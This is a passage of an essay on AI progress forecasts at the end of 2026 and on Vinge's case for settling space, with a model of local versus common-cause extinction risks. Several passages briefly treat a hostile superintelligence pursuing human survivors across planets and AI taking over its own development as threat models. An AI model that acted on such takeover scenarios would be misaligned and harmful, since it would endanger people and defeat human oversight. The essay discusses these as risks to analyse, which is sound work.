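Errors in the horizon itself have a limited effect on the trend. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

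Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon has kept doubling at the same rate or faster through the harder range, AI has probably improved more than the trend indicates.

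A bigger problem is that AI's recent acceleration has been mainly in programming and mathematics, according to Epoch AI. Companies train models heavily on these fields because a computer can check the answers. METR added some tasks that require judgment. When models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI running a laboratory would have to choose which experiments are worth doing, which is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

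Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear which horizon would be long enough or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

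### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but its members' median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of happening, were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

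*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's forecasts had barely changed in August, but they changed a great deal in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Of the two events, this one is closer to Vinge's singularity.

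Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, gives a date between July and the end of 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

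The agreement offers limited reassurance because much of the evidence comes from one company, and METR could not publish most of what it found most informative there. The full model had also put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. After a miss that large, the model may be wrong in other ways too, and the group had not worked out why it failed.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

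| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level machine | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
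| Mowshowitz | 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

### The case for later dates

The best current argument for later dates comes from records of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs inside their own companies. Naam estimates from general test scores that the best models of 1 September should have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for real research tasks, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes.

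Part of this gap comes from Naam's estimate. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that METR's 80 percent horizon would be about 6 hours at the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Six hours is still 30 times OpenAI's figure.

If both horizons grow equally fast, the gap between them causes only a limited delay. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 30 takes about a year and a half to close, and a factor of 133 about two years. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, which is more important because continued slow growth could delay automated research by many years. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.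 Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test at Epoch AI that supports Naam's view. Six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, attempted tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, but even the best models may still do an employee's work poorly. That would have to change within about a year for the forecasts for 2027 to be right.

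### How earlier forecasts did

Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it, although sceptics often say that AI forecasters are too optimistic. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

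AI has improved at mathematics faster than forecasters expected. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

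These errors probably had shared causes. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many forecasters, including Todd, guessed somewhere between the old pace and the new. The new pace held, so they all underestimated progress. Many of the predictions were also about tests whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, which is consistent with Naam's finding that AI does worse at real work.

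A forecast can quickly look wrong and then recover, as Cotra's did in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But METR had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR measured it on different tasks.

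The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that automated research must be decades away. It is weaker evidence that automated research will arrive in 2027, because forecasters who have underestimated progress for 18 months may now overcorrect. Todd did not score any forecasts of a singularity, and older forecasts of one, such as Good's, have mostly been too early.

### Dates and inevitability

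A forecaster can give a median date for an event and still see a large chance that it never happens, even though the date can make the event sound certain. For example, a forecaster whose median date for superintelligence is 2030 might give it a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, a 20 percent chance of arriving later and a 30 percent chance of never arriving.

Many forecasts also leave out decisions that would prevent the predicted event. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they published their dates partly to argue for one, so their forecast can't be evidence that governments and companies will refuse to slow down. Von Foerster also published a date in the hope that people would make it wrong, and they did, mostly for reasons unrelated to his forecast.

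Even if AI soon automates AI research, an intelligence explosion may not follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would come afterwards. Davidson calls the explosion "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, and many years of fast but ordinary progress could follow.

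If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, Vinge will have been wrong about the timing, but the singularity could still come later. Mowshowitz advises people to prepare for both early and late arrivals, since a plan is bad if it needs more time than AI allows or if it fails when the crucial events don't come in 2027.

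## The case for settling space if no singularity comes

Vinge gave his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think thousands of years ahead. He still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, but nobody can usefully plan for what follows one. So he looked at futures without a singularity, where "planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance". He also assumed that nobody would ever travel faster than light.

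### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge pictured ageing nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. In his scenario, it never comes because people never learn to write the software for it. As computers get faster, companies attempt larger projects, which fail so badly that they have to be abandoned. Automation fails too. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Customers who can't use faster chips stop buying them, so manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stalls for lack of better computers. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structure is simple. People end up with wonderful entertainment and enormous databases but no machine intelligence, and they call the period the Age of Failed Dreams.

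He had described a similar future two years earlier in *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), calling it "Legacy Software Forever". He proposed a half-serious law that software's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so a computer with a million units of power would be just twice as effective as one with a thousand.

Most of Vinge's symptoms are missing in 2026. AI writes most of Google's production code, though usually with human help, so software is no longer purely the work of human engineers. Demand for chips hasn't collapsed, and researchers worry about having too little computing power for their experiments. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find is also hard to reconcile with a failure to "do the software". In the 2005 talk, Vinge listed programming by training and teaching among the things to expect near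 a singularity, and companies make today's AI in roughly this way.

Parts of this scenario still fit the evidence, so an Age of Failed Dreams could yet begin before 2040. The logarithmic law resembles Thorstad's objection that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. AI also does much worse at real work than on tests, so customers might decide they have bought more chips than they can use.

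Vinge's case for settlement would hold even if something other than bad software prevented the singularity. A lasting ban on superintelligence would also leave ordinary people in charge of a long future, as would a shortage of computing power that kept machines from ever passing the human level.

### Three long-run scenarios

Vinge saw some benefits in slower progress. People might catch up on discoveries they had been too busy to make. They might even rewrite the last century's bad software, though he doubted it. But he thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might get worse, because the threats from war and environmental damage would remain.

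To show what could follow, Vinge plotted the power of each era's most powerful machines against population. The line begins with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes through a billion people with one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches today's 13-gigawatt power plants. The Black Death barely shows. He then extended the line in three ways.

In "A Return to MADness", countries under environmental stress resume threatening each other with mutual assured destruction. Deterrence fails on one "bad afternoon", and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known predictions of nuclear winter, but he noted that war planners keep raising how much damage they consider acceptable. He also thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when countries might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within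 days, perhaps without any conscious political trigger.

Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, argues that nuclear war is inevitable in the long term if countries keep relying on deterrence. Small annual risks add up over the periods Vinge had in mind. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 39 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over a thousand years.

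"The Golden Age" is the optimistic scenario. The population falls peacefully to around 3 billion, everyone lives well, and education and the internet help ordinary people behave more wisely than their elites. At a decline of half a percent a year, today's population of 8.3 billion would take about two centuries to reach that level. Vinge wanted research into extending healthy life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. He thought very old but youthful people might help humanity as much as tribe members aged 35 to 65 helped the earliest humans.

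In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who find lost tools and techniques. According to the foundation's summary, Vinge thought this scenario the most probable of the three, though in his slides he said only that it was more plausible than the Golden Age. He admitted that almost nobody knows anything about such cycles, "except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth".

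### Two reasons to settle space

The first reason to settle space is that people living elsewhere might survive a disaster that kills everyone on Earth. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes humans as their own worst enemies in the short term, "all trapped in one very small place". How much settlement helps depends on which dangers the settlements share with Earth.

Vinge's second, less familiar reason is that space settlement would give humanity more than one history to learn from. People can't tell from their own lives how dangerous a diet is, but researchers can find out by following thousands of people, as they have done since 1948 in Framingham, Massachusetts. Humanity has only one history to study, so surviving the Cold War doesn't show how risky nuclear deterrence was, and nobody has seen how quickly an industrial civilisation recovers from collapse. Vinge imagined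 dozens, hundreds or eventually thousands of separate human histories, whose peoples would share their experience by radio over the centuries. The radio network would need only 1980s technology.

Learning from other settlements' catastrophes takes many more settlements than insurance does. Suppose a way of running a society has a 1 percent chance per century of destroying it. If ten settlements try it for a century, there is a 90 percent chance that all of them survive and conclude that it is safe. If a thousand try it, about ten are destroyed and the others learn of the danger. These lessons may also transfer badly, since a policy that works for 5,000 people in a sealed habitat could fail on a planet of billions.

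Vinge did not intend settlement as an alternative to the singularity or a way to avoid it. He also was not convinced that superhuman AIs would exterminate people, because he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. He answered "About four hours" when asked how long machines might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

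He credited three scientists with reviving interest in settlement. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought humanity could face extinction if it failed to colonise space within a century, according to a 2018 Nautilus article by the philosopher Émile Torres. The physicist Freeman Dyson had been imagining homes on comets since the early 1970s. The astronomer Martin Rees expected human outposts across the solar system, beginning with Mars or the asteroids, according to Centauri Dreams' *Starflight* (2013).

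Rees later rejected mass emigration. In his 2018 book *On the Future*, he called it a dangerous delusion to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems, and said that dealing with climate change would be easy compared with making Mars habitable. He still hoped that a few adventurers would settle there. This is compatible with Vinge's argument, which requires only some people to live independently of Earth.

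### Earth first, and other worlds

A common objection is that settling space would distract people from cleaning up Earth. Vinge said this view was probably "beyond logical debate", and added in a 2008 note that anyone who relied on the kindness of Mother Earth was ignoring twentieth-century science. His reply is too dismissive, because money spent on settlements can't also pay for other protection. Ćirković (2019) gives a better answer in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* by noting that obesity costs the United States about twelve times as much a year as its space programme. But a self-sufficient settlement might cost far more than present programmes.

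The philosopher Ian Stoner suggests cheaper protection, such as seed banks and systems for detecting and diverting asteroids. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that asteroid detection helps only against asteroids, and that adequate protection on Earth would require a huge series of bunkers with supplies for thousands of years. Bunkers might still be better value for surviving a single disaster, but they would not provide Vinge's separate histories, because their occupants would be waiting to rejoin the old one.

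Stoner also objects that people would carry war and environmental destruction with them to Mars. Gottlieb accepts that a nuclear war could break out there, but a war on Earth need not spread to Mars, so settlers there could survive it. Perkovich (2022) adds a reason to deal with conflict on Earth first. If accidents or fighting in orbit set off a chain of collisions, the debris could prevent people from using space to solve anything.

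Others ask who would benefit, or, as the scholar Konrad Szocik puts it, "A refuge for whom?" *We the Living*, a defence of settlement, replies that all living people belong to one biological humanity, so there are no separate humanities to choose between. This addresses the survival of the species but not fairness, since somebody would still have to decide who gets a place and who pays.

Vinge accepted the objection that other worlds may already be occupied. He considered the existence of other intelligent life and the possibility of a singularity to be two of the most important practical mysteries people face. Ćirković argues that aliens would be a reason to expand, because staying at home would leave the rest of the galaxy to them and keep humanity an easy target if they were hostile.

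Even a lifeless Mars might deserve protection. Stoner argues that people may destroy or badly disturb an object of scientific interest only if this doesn't threaten its value and they have no adequate alternative. Gottlieb replies by imagining that the best hope of curing cancer is a vial inside a newly discovered pyramid, and that people can get it only by destroying the pyramid. He argues that if destroying the pyramid would be permissible, so is disturbing Mars to protect humanity from extinction. The comparison works only if a settlement is one of the best available protections.

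Vinge argued that the asteroid belt might offer more wealth than Earth, in answer to the complaint that nowhere else in the solar system can support a civilisation. He added that even the stars are not too far away over tens of thousands of years. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take a little over 400 years to reach the nearest one. Gottlieb argues for settling Mars, which has plenty of ice, a day of about 24 hours and a thin atmosphere that gives some protection from radiation. Even if Mars proved a poor permanent home, settlers could turn its ice into rocket fuel for journeys to better places.

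Under the Wheel of Time, a space settlement might escape Earth's collapses but be unable to survive one of its own. Survivors who lose their technology on Earth can go back to farming or hunting, but on Mars they would suffocate. A reader of Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) makes a similar point, that people on another world would probably need technology at least as good as today's to stay alive.

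### Cheap launch as a weapon

Vinge's plan needed much cheaper launches, and he partly conceded the objection that these would be dangerous. He said cheap access to space was "very close to having a WMD [weapons of mass destruction] capability", but accepted this as a "hopefully small" short-term risk in return for greater safety later. He also feared that an arms race was the most likely way for launches to become cheap.

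Cheap rockets are dangerous mainly because they can carry nuclear warheads and would eventually let people move asteroids. Dropping heavy objects from orbit is a lesser danger. An object in low orbit moves at nearly 8 kilometres a second, which gives it about seven times the energy of its own weight in TNT. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would therefore take about 1,800 tonnes of metal, even if none of it slowed down or burned up on the way.

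The political scientist Daniel Deudney builds a case against settlement on this danger in *Dark Skies* (Deudney, 2020), concluding that colonising space "is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*). He argues that space has already made people less safe, because long-range missiles travel through it and make nuclear war more likely. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* objects that this is like blaming the car industry for tanks, since the American civilian programme stopped relying on military missiles after its first launchers. In any case, giving up settlement would not remove the missiles, so the more important question is what settlements would add.

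Deudney expects space settlements to create new rivals, according to Fenwick's (2022) *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*. He thinks the geography of space would make a common government impossible. Settlers would adapt their bodies to new environments, their values would diverge, and these differences would feed conflict. Earth would be especially exposed because its strong gravity makes it easy to hit from space and hard to defend. Fear of attack might push Earth into a totalitarian world government. Deudney therefore wants people to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries.

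### Whether distance leads to war or peace

Torres, who drew on Deudney's work before the book appeared, makes a similar argument about settlements around other stars. Evolution and technology would turn the settlers into different species with different ideologies, and these species would struggle to understand or trust each other. One species would build defences, another would mistake them for preparations to attack, and both would arm themselves even if neither wanted war. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

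People on Earth escape such dilemmas partly through governments with courts and police, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would be too slow. A radio message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years, and a police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. Deterrence would also fail, because a victim surrounded by countless species might not know which one to retaliate against. Each species might then strike first out of fear. Torres concluded in the journal *Futures* that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

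The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) that the argument shows at most that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He thinks isolation would reduce the danger, since people who share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He sees no reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing, and thinks a crowded Earth might be riskier.

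Rendall makes the same case from history. Distance once made war between Europe and the Americas difficult and pointless, and Bolivia and Bhutan hardly interact, so they don't fight. According to one theory, South American countries have fought so few wars because barriers such as the Amazon leave them with fewer reasons and fewer ways to fight. Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that a bomb doesn't matter if nobody can deliver it to the next island, and matters less if delivery takes so long that the islanders can prepare.

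Ćirković adds that an invading fleet would have to cross interstellar space to fight defenders with the resources of an entire planetary system, and that plunder would make little sense when the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. He also objects that Torres treats all kinds of settlement alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and those between nearby stars take years or decades, much as they did in ancient empires. Many of the problems Torres describes would arise only at greater distances, and people would settle places like Mars first.

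Interstellar distances would prevent a common government, but they would also make war hard. War would be easier within the solar system, though settlements there could negotiate and inspect each other. This is only partly reassuring, because countries on Earth can talk instantly and still point nuclear weapons at one another. Deudney's warning about war between rival settlements near Earth is more persuasive than Torres's about war between distant stars.

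### Beams, asteroids and self-copying machines

Distance might not protect against some weapons. Deudney suggests that giant lasers could strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Light takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target.

A laser beam weakens with distance because it spreads. When Mars is closest, an infrared beam from a mirror 10 metres wide would cover a spot about 13 kilometres across. Matching the strength of sunlight at Earth over that spot would take some 190 gigawatts, the output of about fifteen of the largest power plants on Vinge's graph. A mirror a kilometre wide would focus the same power to ten thousand times that strength, which could destroy a habitat. At the nearest star, even that beam would be nearly 100,000 kilometres wide and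 harmless. Rendall asked whether interstellar death rays were feasible. Judging by these numbers, they would need enormously larger mirrors. Lasers therefore weaken his argument far more inside the solar system than outside it.

Deudney worries most about asteroids. In 1964 the writers Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres wide as the ultimate deterrent. Its impact would release as much energy as several million megatons of TNT. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Shortly before the test, Deudney had warned in Open Forum's *Planet wars* that essentially the same technology can divert an asteroid from Earth or aim one at it. He wanted to keep the technology because asteroids will eventually hit Earth if nobody diverts them, but he wanted a consortium of leading countries to control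 it.

According to the abstract of *Dark Skies*, asteroid bombs could have millions of times the destructive power of all nuclear weapons. That looks exaggerated for any asteroid people might soon move. Figures from the book, given in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, put the impact that killed the dinosaurs at 100 million megatons, about 7,700 times the 13,000 megatons of all nuclear weapons since 1945. But an impact that large could cause human extinction, so the exaggeration hardly weakens the warning.

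Aiming is a more serious obstacle. Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an attacker would have to time an asteroid's arrival to within minutes after a journey that might last years, while a defender needs only to make it miss. Founders Pledge calculates that even an asteroid travelling at 240,000 miles an hour would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, giving a defender time to deflect it. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide and aim. An attacker could also use each asteroid only once, and a large one would ruin whatever the attacker hoped to capture.

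Founders Pledge acknowledges that settlement would remove some of these obstacles. A country on Earth that dropped a huge asteroid on its enemy would suffer from the effects on the climate too, but a settlement on Mars would not. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt, and settlers there might routinely move asteroids for mining. Founders Pledge still thinks such attacks are unlikely, because a civilisation able to make them would probably have better weapons.

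Self-copying machines are harder to dismiss. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) considers probes that mine each new planetary system for materials, build copies of themselves and attack any civilisation they find. Rendall's argument that war would be pointless gives little reassurance here, because a single group with strange motives could release the probes and never have to act again. Stone guesses that such machines are certainly possible and that, once released, they would have a 75 percent chance of ending a galaxy-wide civilisation.

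One reader of Stone's essay replied that people could defend themselves against the probes. A few machines arriving in an inhabited system would need time to mine and multiply, while the inhabitants would already have factories and could be watching for them. This defence might fail if the system were poorly prepared, or if the probes had already multiplied in empty systems. The danger grows with the number of settlements, since each is another place where somebody might build the probes. Vinge wanted as many as thousands of separate histories so that people could learn from each other's mistakes, but if one settlement built the probes, the others might not survive to learn from it.

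Deudney's alternative has dangers too. The Space Review faults him for never comparing his six threats from settlement, which include war and totalitarian government, with a future in which everyone stays on Earth. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) finds little support in the book for the prediction that his policies would work better. Fenwick adds that Deudney says too little about the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. If one country broke the agreement, the others might fear letting it gain a military advantage in space, which could start the arms race Deudney wants to prevent. Staying on Earth would also leave everyone exposed to Vinge's "bad afternoon" for those extra centuries.

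## When a second settlement reduces the risk of extinction

A settlement on Mars would help humanity survive a nuclear war on Earth only if the settlers survived both the war and the loss of supplies that followed. A settlement's value as a hedge depends on which dangers it would share with Earth, so a very dangerous future is not by itself a reason to build one.

### One planet or several

A local danger would destroy one settlement and leave the others standing. A common-cause danger would destroy every settlement, at once or in succession.

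Let *N* be the number of self-sufficient settlements, counting Earth as one. In a given century, let *c* be the probability of a common-cause disaster and *p* the probability that a local disaster destroys any particular settlement. Humanity dies out if there is a common-cause disaster, or if there is none but local disasters happen to destroy all *N* settlements. If the local disasters are independent of one another, the chance of extinction in that century is

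*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*N*

Here are two imaginary worlds that are equally dangerous for a humanity confined to Earth.

| Settlements, including Earth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly local dangers** (*p* = 10%, *c* = 1%) | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| **Mostly common-cause dangers** (*p* = 1%, *c* = 10%) | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A second settlement removes more than four-fifths of the risk when most dangers are local, but less than a tenth when most are common-cause. No number of settlements can bring the risk below *c*, so after the second or third, people would do better to work on the common-cause dangers directly.

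A second settlement can reduce the risk of extinction even if it is less safe than Earth. Suppose that in the world of mostly local dangers, a Mars settlement had a 50 percent chance per century of dying out from its own accidents. The risk of extinction would be 1% + 99% × 10% × 50%, or about 6.0 percent, so the settlement would still remove almost half of the original risk.

Dependence on Earth is just as damaging as fragility. Suppose the settlement's local risk is only 10 percent, but in half the cases where a local disaster destroys Earth, the settlers die for lack of spare parts or medicines. In the other half they still face their own 10 percent risk, so their total chance of dying after such a disaster is 55 percent. The risk of extinction is then 1% + 99% × 10% × 55%, or about 6.4 percent. If the settlement always died soon after Earth, the risk would stay at 10.9 percent however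 many people lived there.

Survivors also need to be able to start again somewhere else. If most dangers are local, humanity has a 32 percent chance of lasting a thousand years on Earth alone. With two settlements, the chance rises to 82 percent if the survivors of each disaster replace the lost settlement before the next century begins. If they never replace it, the chance is 52 percent, because the first loss leaves humanity with only one settlement.

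None of these figures is a forecast. Nick D and Rob S (2019) point out in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* that people have very little directly applicable historical data on disasters of this kind and struggle to defend precise probabilities. But the formula is useful even without precise probabilities, because it shows that the case for settlement depends on how a given total risk divides between *p* and *c*.

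### Which dangers would stop at one planet

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord accepts that a growing number of independent settlements could survive indefinitely. For example, suppose there is one settlement in the first century, two in the second and so on. Each has a 10 percent chance per century of being destroyed by a local disaster, and the survivors replace every loss. The chance of extinction is 10 percent in the first century, 1 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third. The risk shrinks so quickly that humanity has an 89 percent chance of never dying out. But adding a 1 percent risk per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once would cut the chance of lasting ten thousand years to about a third and make eventual extinction certain.

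Ord concludes that settlement would help but be far from sufficient. He thinks disease, war, tyranny and a permanent commitment to bad values are partly correlated, meaning that if they strike one planet, they are somewhat more likely to strike others. In a passage that Rendall quotes in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord describes unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's, as "almost completely correlated" across planets. He says the same of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

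Vacuum collapse would spread to Mars automatically, but a superintelligence would have to try to reach Mars and succeed. Ord's claim about AI is therefore less certain, and it would be wrong if settlers could isolate themselves well enough. It is still a reasonable starting point, because a machine that had defeated everyone on Earth could use Earth's industry against a much smaller population elsewhere.

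| Danger | Local or common-cause? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Local | A natural asteroid hits one planet, and a second huge impact soon afterwards is extremely unlikely |
| Supervolcano | Local | The ash and sulphur stay in Earth's atmosphere |
| Nuclear war | Mostly local | Today's missiles can't reach Mars, but the settlers might take sides or need supplies |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly both | An accidental outbreak might never leave Earth, but an attacker could send the germ to other settlements |
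| AI-assisted attack by people | Partly both, more common-cause if the attack uses software | Malicious software can travel by radio, but physical weapons still need a spacecraft |
| World tyranny | Partly both | A government on Earth could control settlers who need its supplies, but independent settlers might resist |
| Hostile superintelligence | Almost entirely common-cause | It could send software or machines after survivors and plan for their defences |

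A danger in the middle of this range adds to both *p* and *c*. If an engineered pandemic had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth, and in a third of those cases it also killed everyone on Mars, it would add roughly 2 percentage points to Earth's local risk and 1 point to the common-cause risk.

A settlement on Mars would protect much better against an accidental pandemic than against a deliberate one. The journey takes six to nine months with present rockets, so most infections would make the crew ill long before they arrived. A disease that can go unnoticed for years, as HIV can, could get through, but a laboratory accident would be unlikely to produce one that was also very contagious and nearly always fatal. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone could hide a sample in the cargo instead of relying on an infected passenger.

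People who use AI as a weapon are a different danger from a superintelligence that acts on its own, because they still have human aims and limits. Most would have no interest in Mars. But a settlement might be easier to destroy than a city of the same size, because software would probably control the air in a sealed habitat, while people in a city can still breathe when hackers shut down the power.

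Tyranny counts as an existential risk if it is permanent, even though people survive it. Distance would make it harder for a world government to police Mars, but a settlement could also become a tyranny, since whoever controlled the air supply would have enormous power over everyone else.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a certain condition lasts, from step risks, which come only with a change. A soldier who keeps his head above the parapet faces a state risk, because his chance of being shot grows with every minute. Asteroids are a state risk for humanity, and so is nuclear war for as long as countries live without a common authority.

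A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Its size usually doesn't depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the machines improve very quickly. The outcome would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the change took milliseconds or hours.

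*State vs. step risk*, a short reference article on the EA Forum, says that natural risks tend to be state risks and risks from human activity tend to be step risks. Since human activity causes most existential risk, the article concludes that most of the danger comes from transitions. That conclusion seems hasty, because people have also created state risks, such as nuclear war. Engineered pandemics look like another, since once many laboratories can make a dangerous germ, somebody might release one in any year.

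A settlement would guard against a state risk for as long as the settlement existed. If it became self-sufficient in 2200, it would not protect against disasters in the next 170 years, but it would help in every century after that. To guard against a step risk, it would have to be ready before the step happened. If superhuman AI arrives by about 2028, as some forecasters expect, no settlement will be ready.

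Even a settlement that was ready when superintelligence arrived might make little difference. If the superintelligence were hostile, it would probably threaten the settlers too. If it were well designed, Bostrom expects it to virtually eliminate the risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either with countermeasures or by settling space itself. A settlement that people built beforehand would be most valuable as a hedge if superintelligence came very late or never came, which is the kind of future Vinge considered in his 2007 talk.

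A second settlement could also make a long pause in AI development safer, because people remain exposed to state risks while they wait. If these risks were the mostly local ones in the example and were spread evenly over the century, the risk of extinction during a fifty-year pause would be 5.6 percent with Earth alone and about 0.8 percent with two settlements. The settlement would hardly matter for a short pause. Bostrom thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was when he wrote.

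### The time of perils

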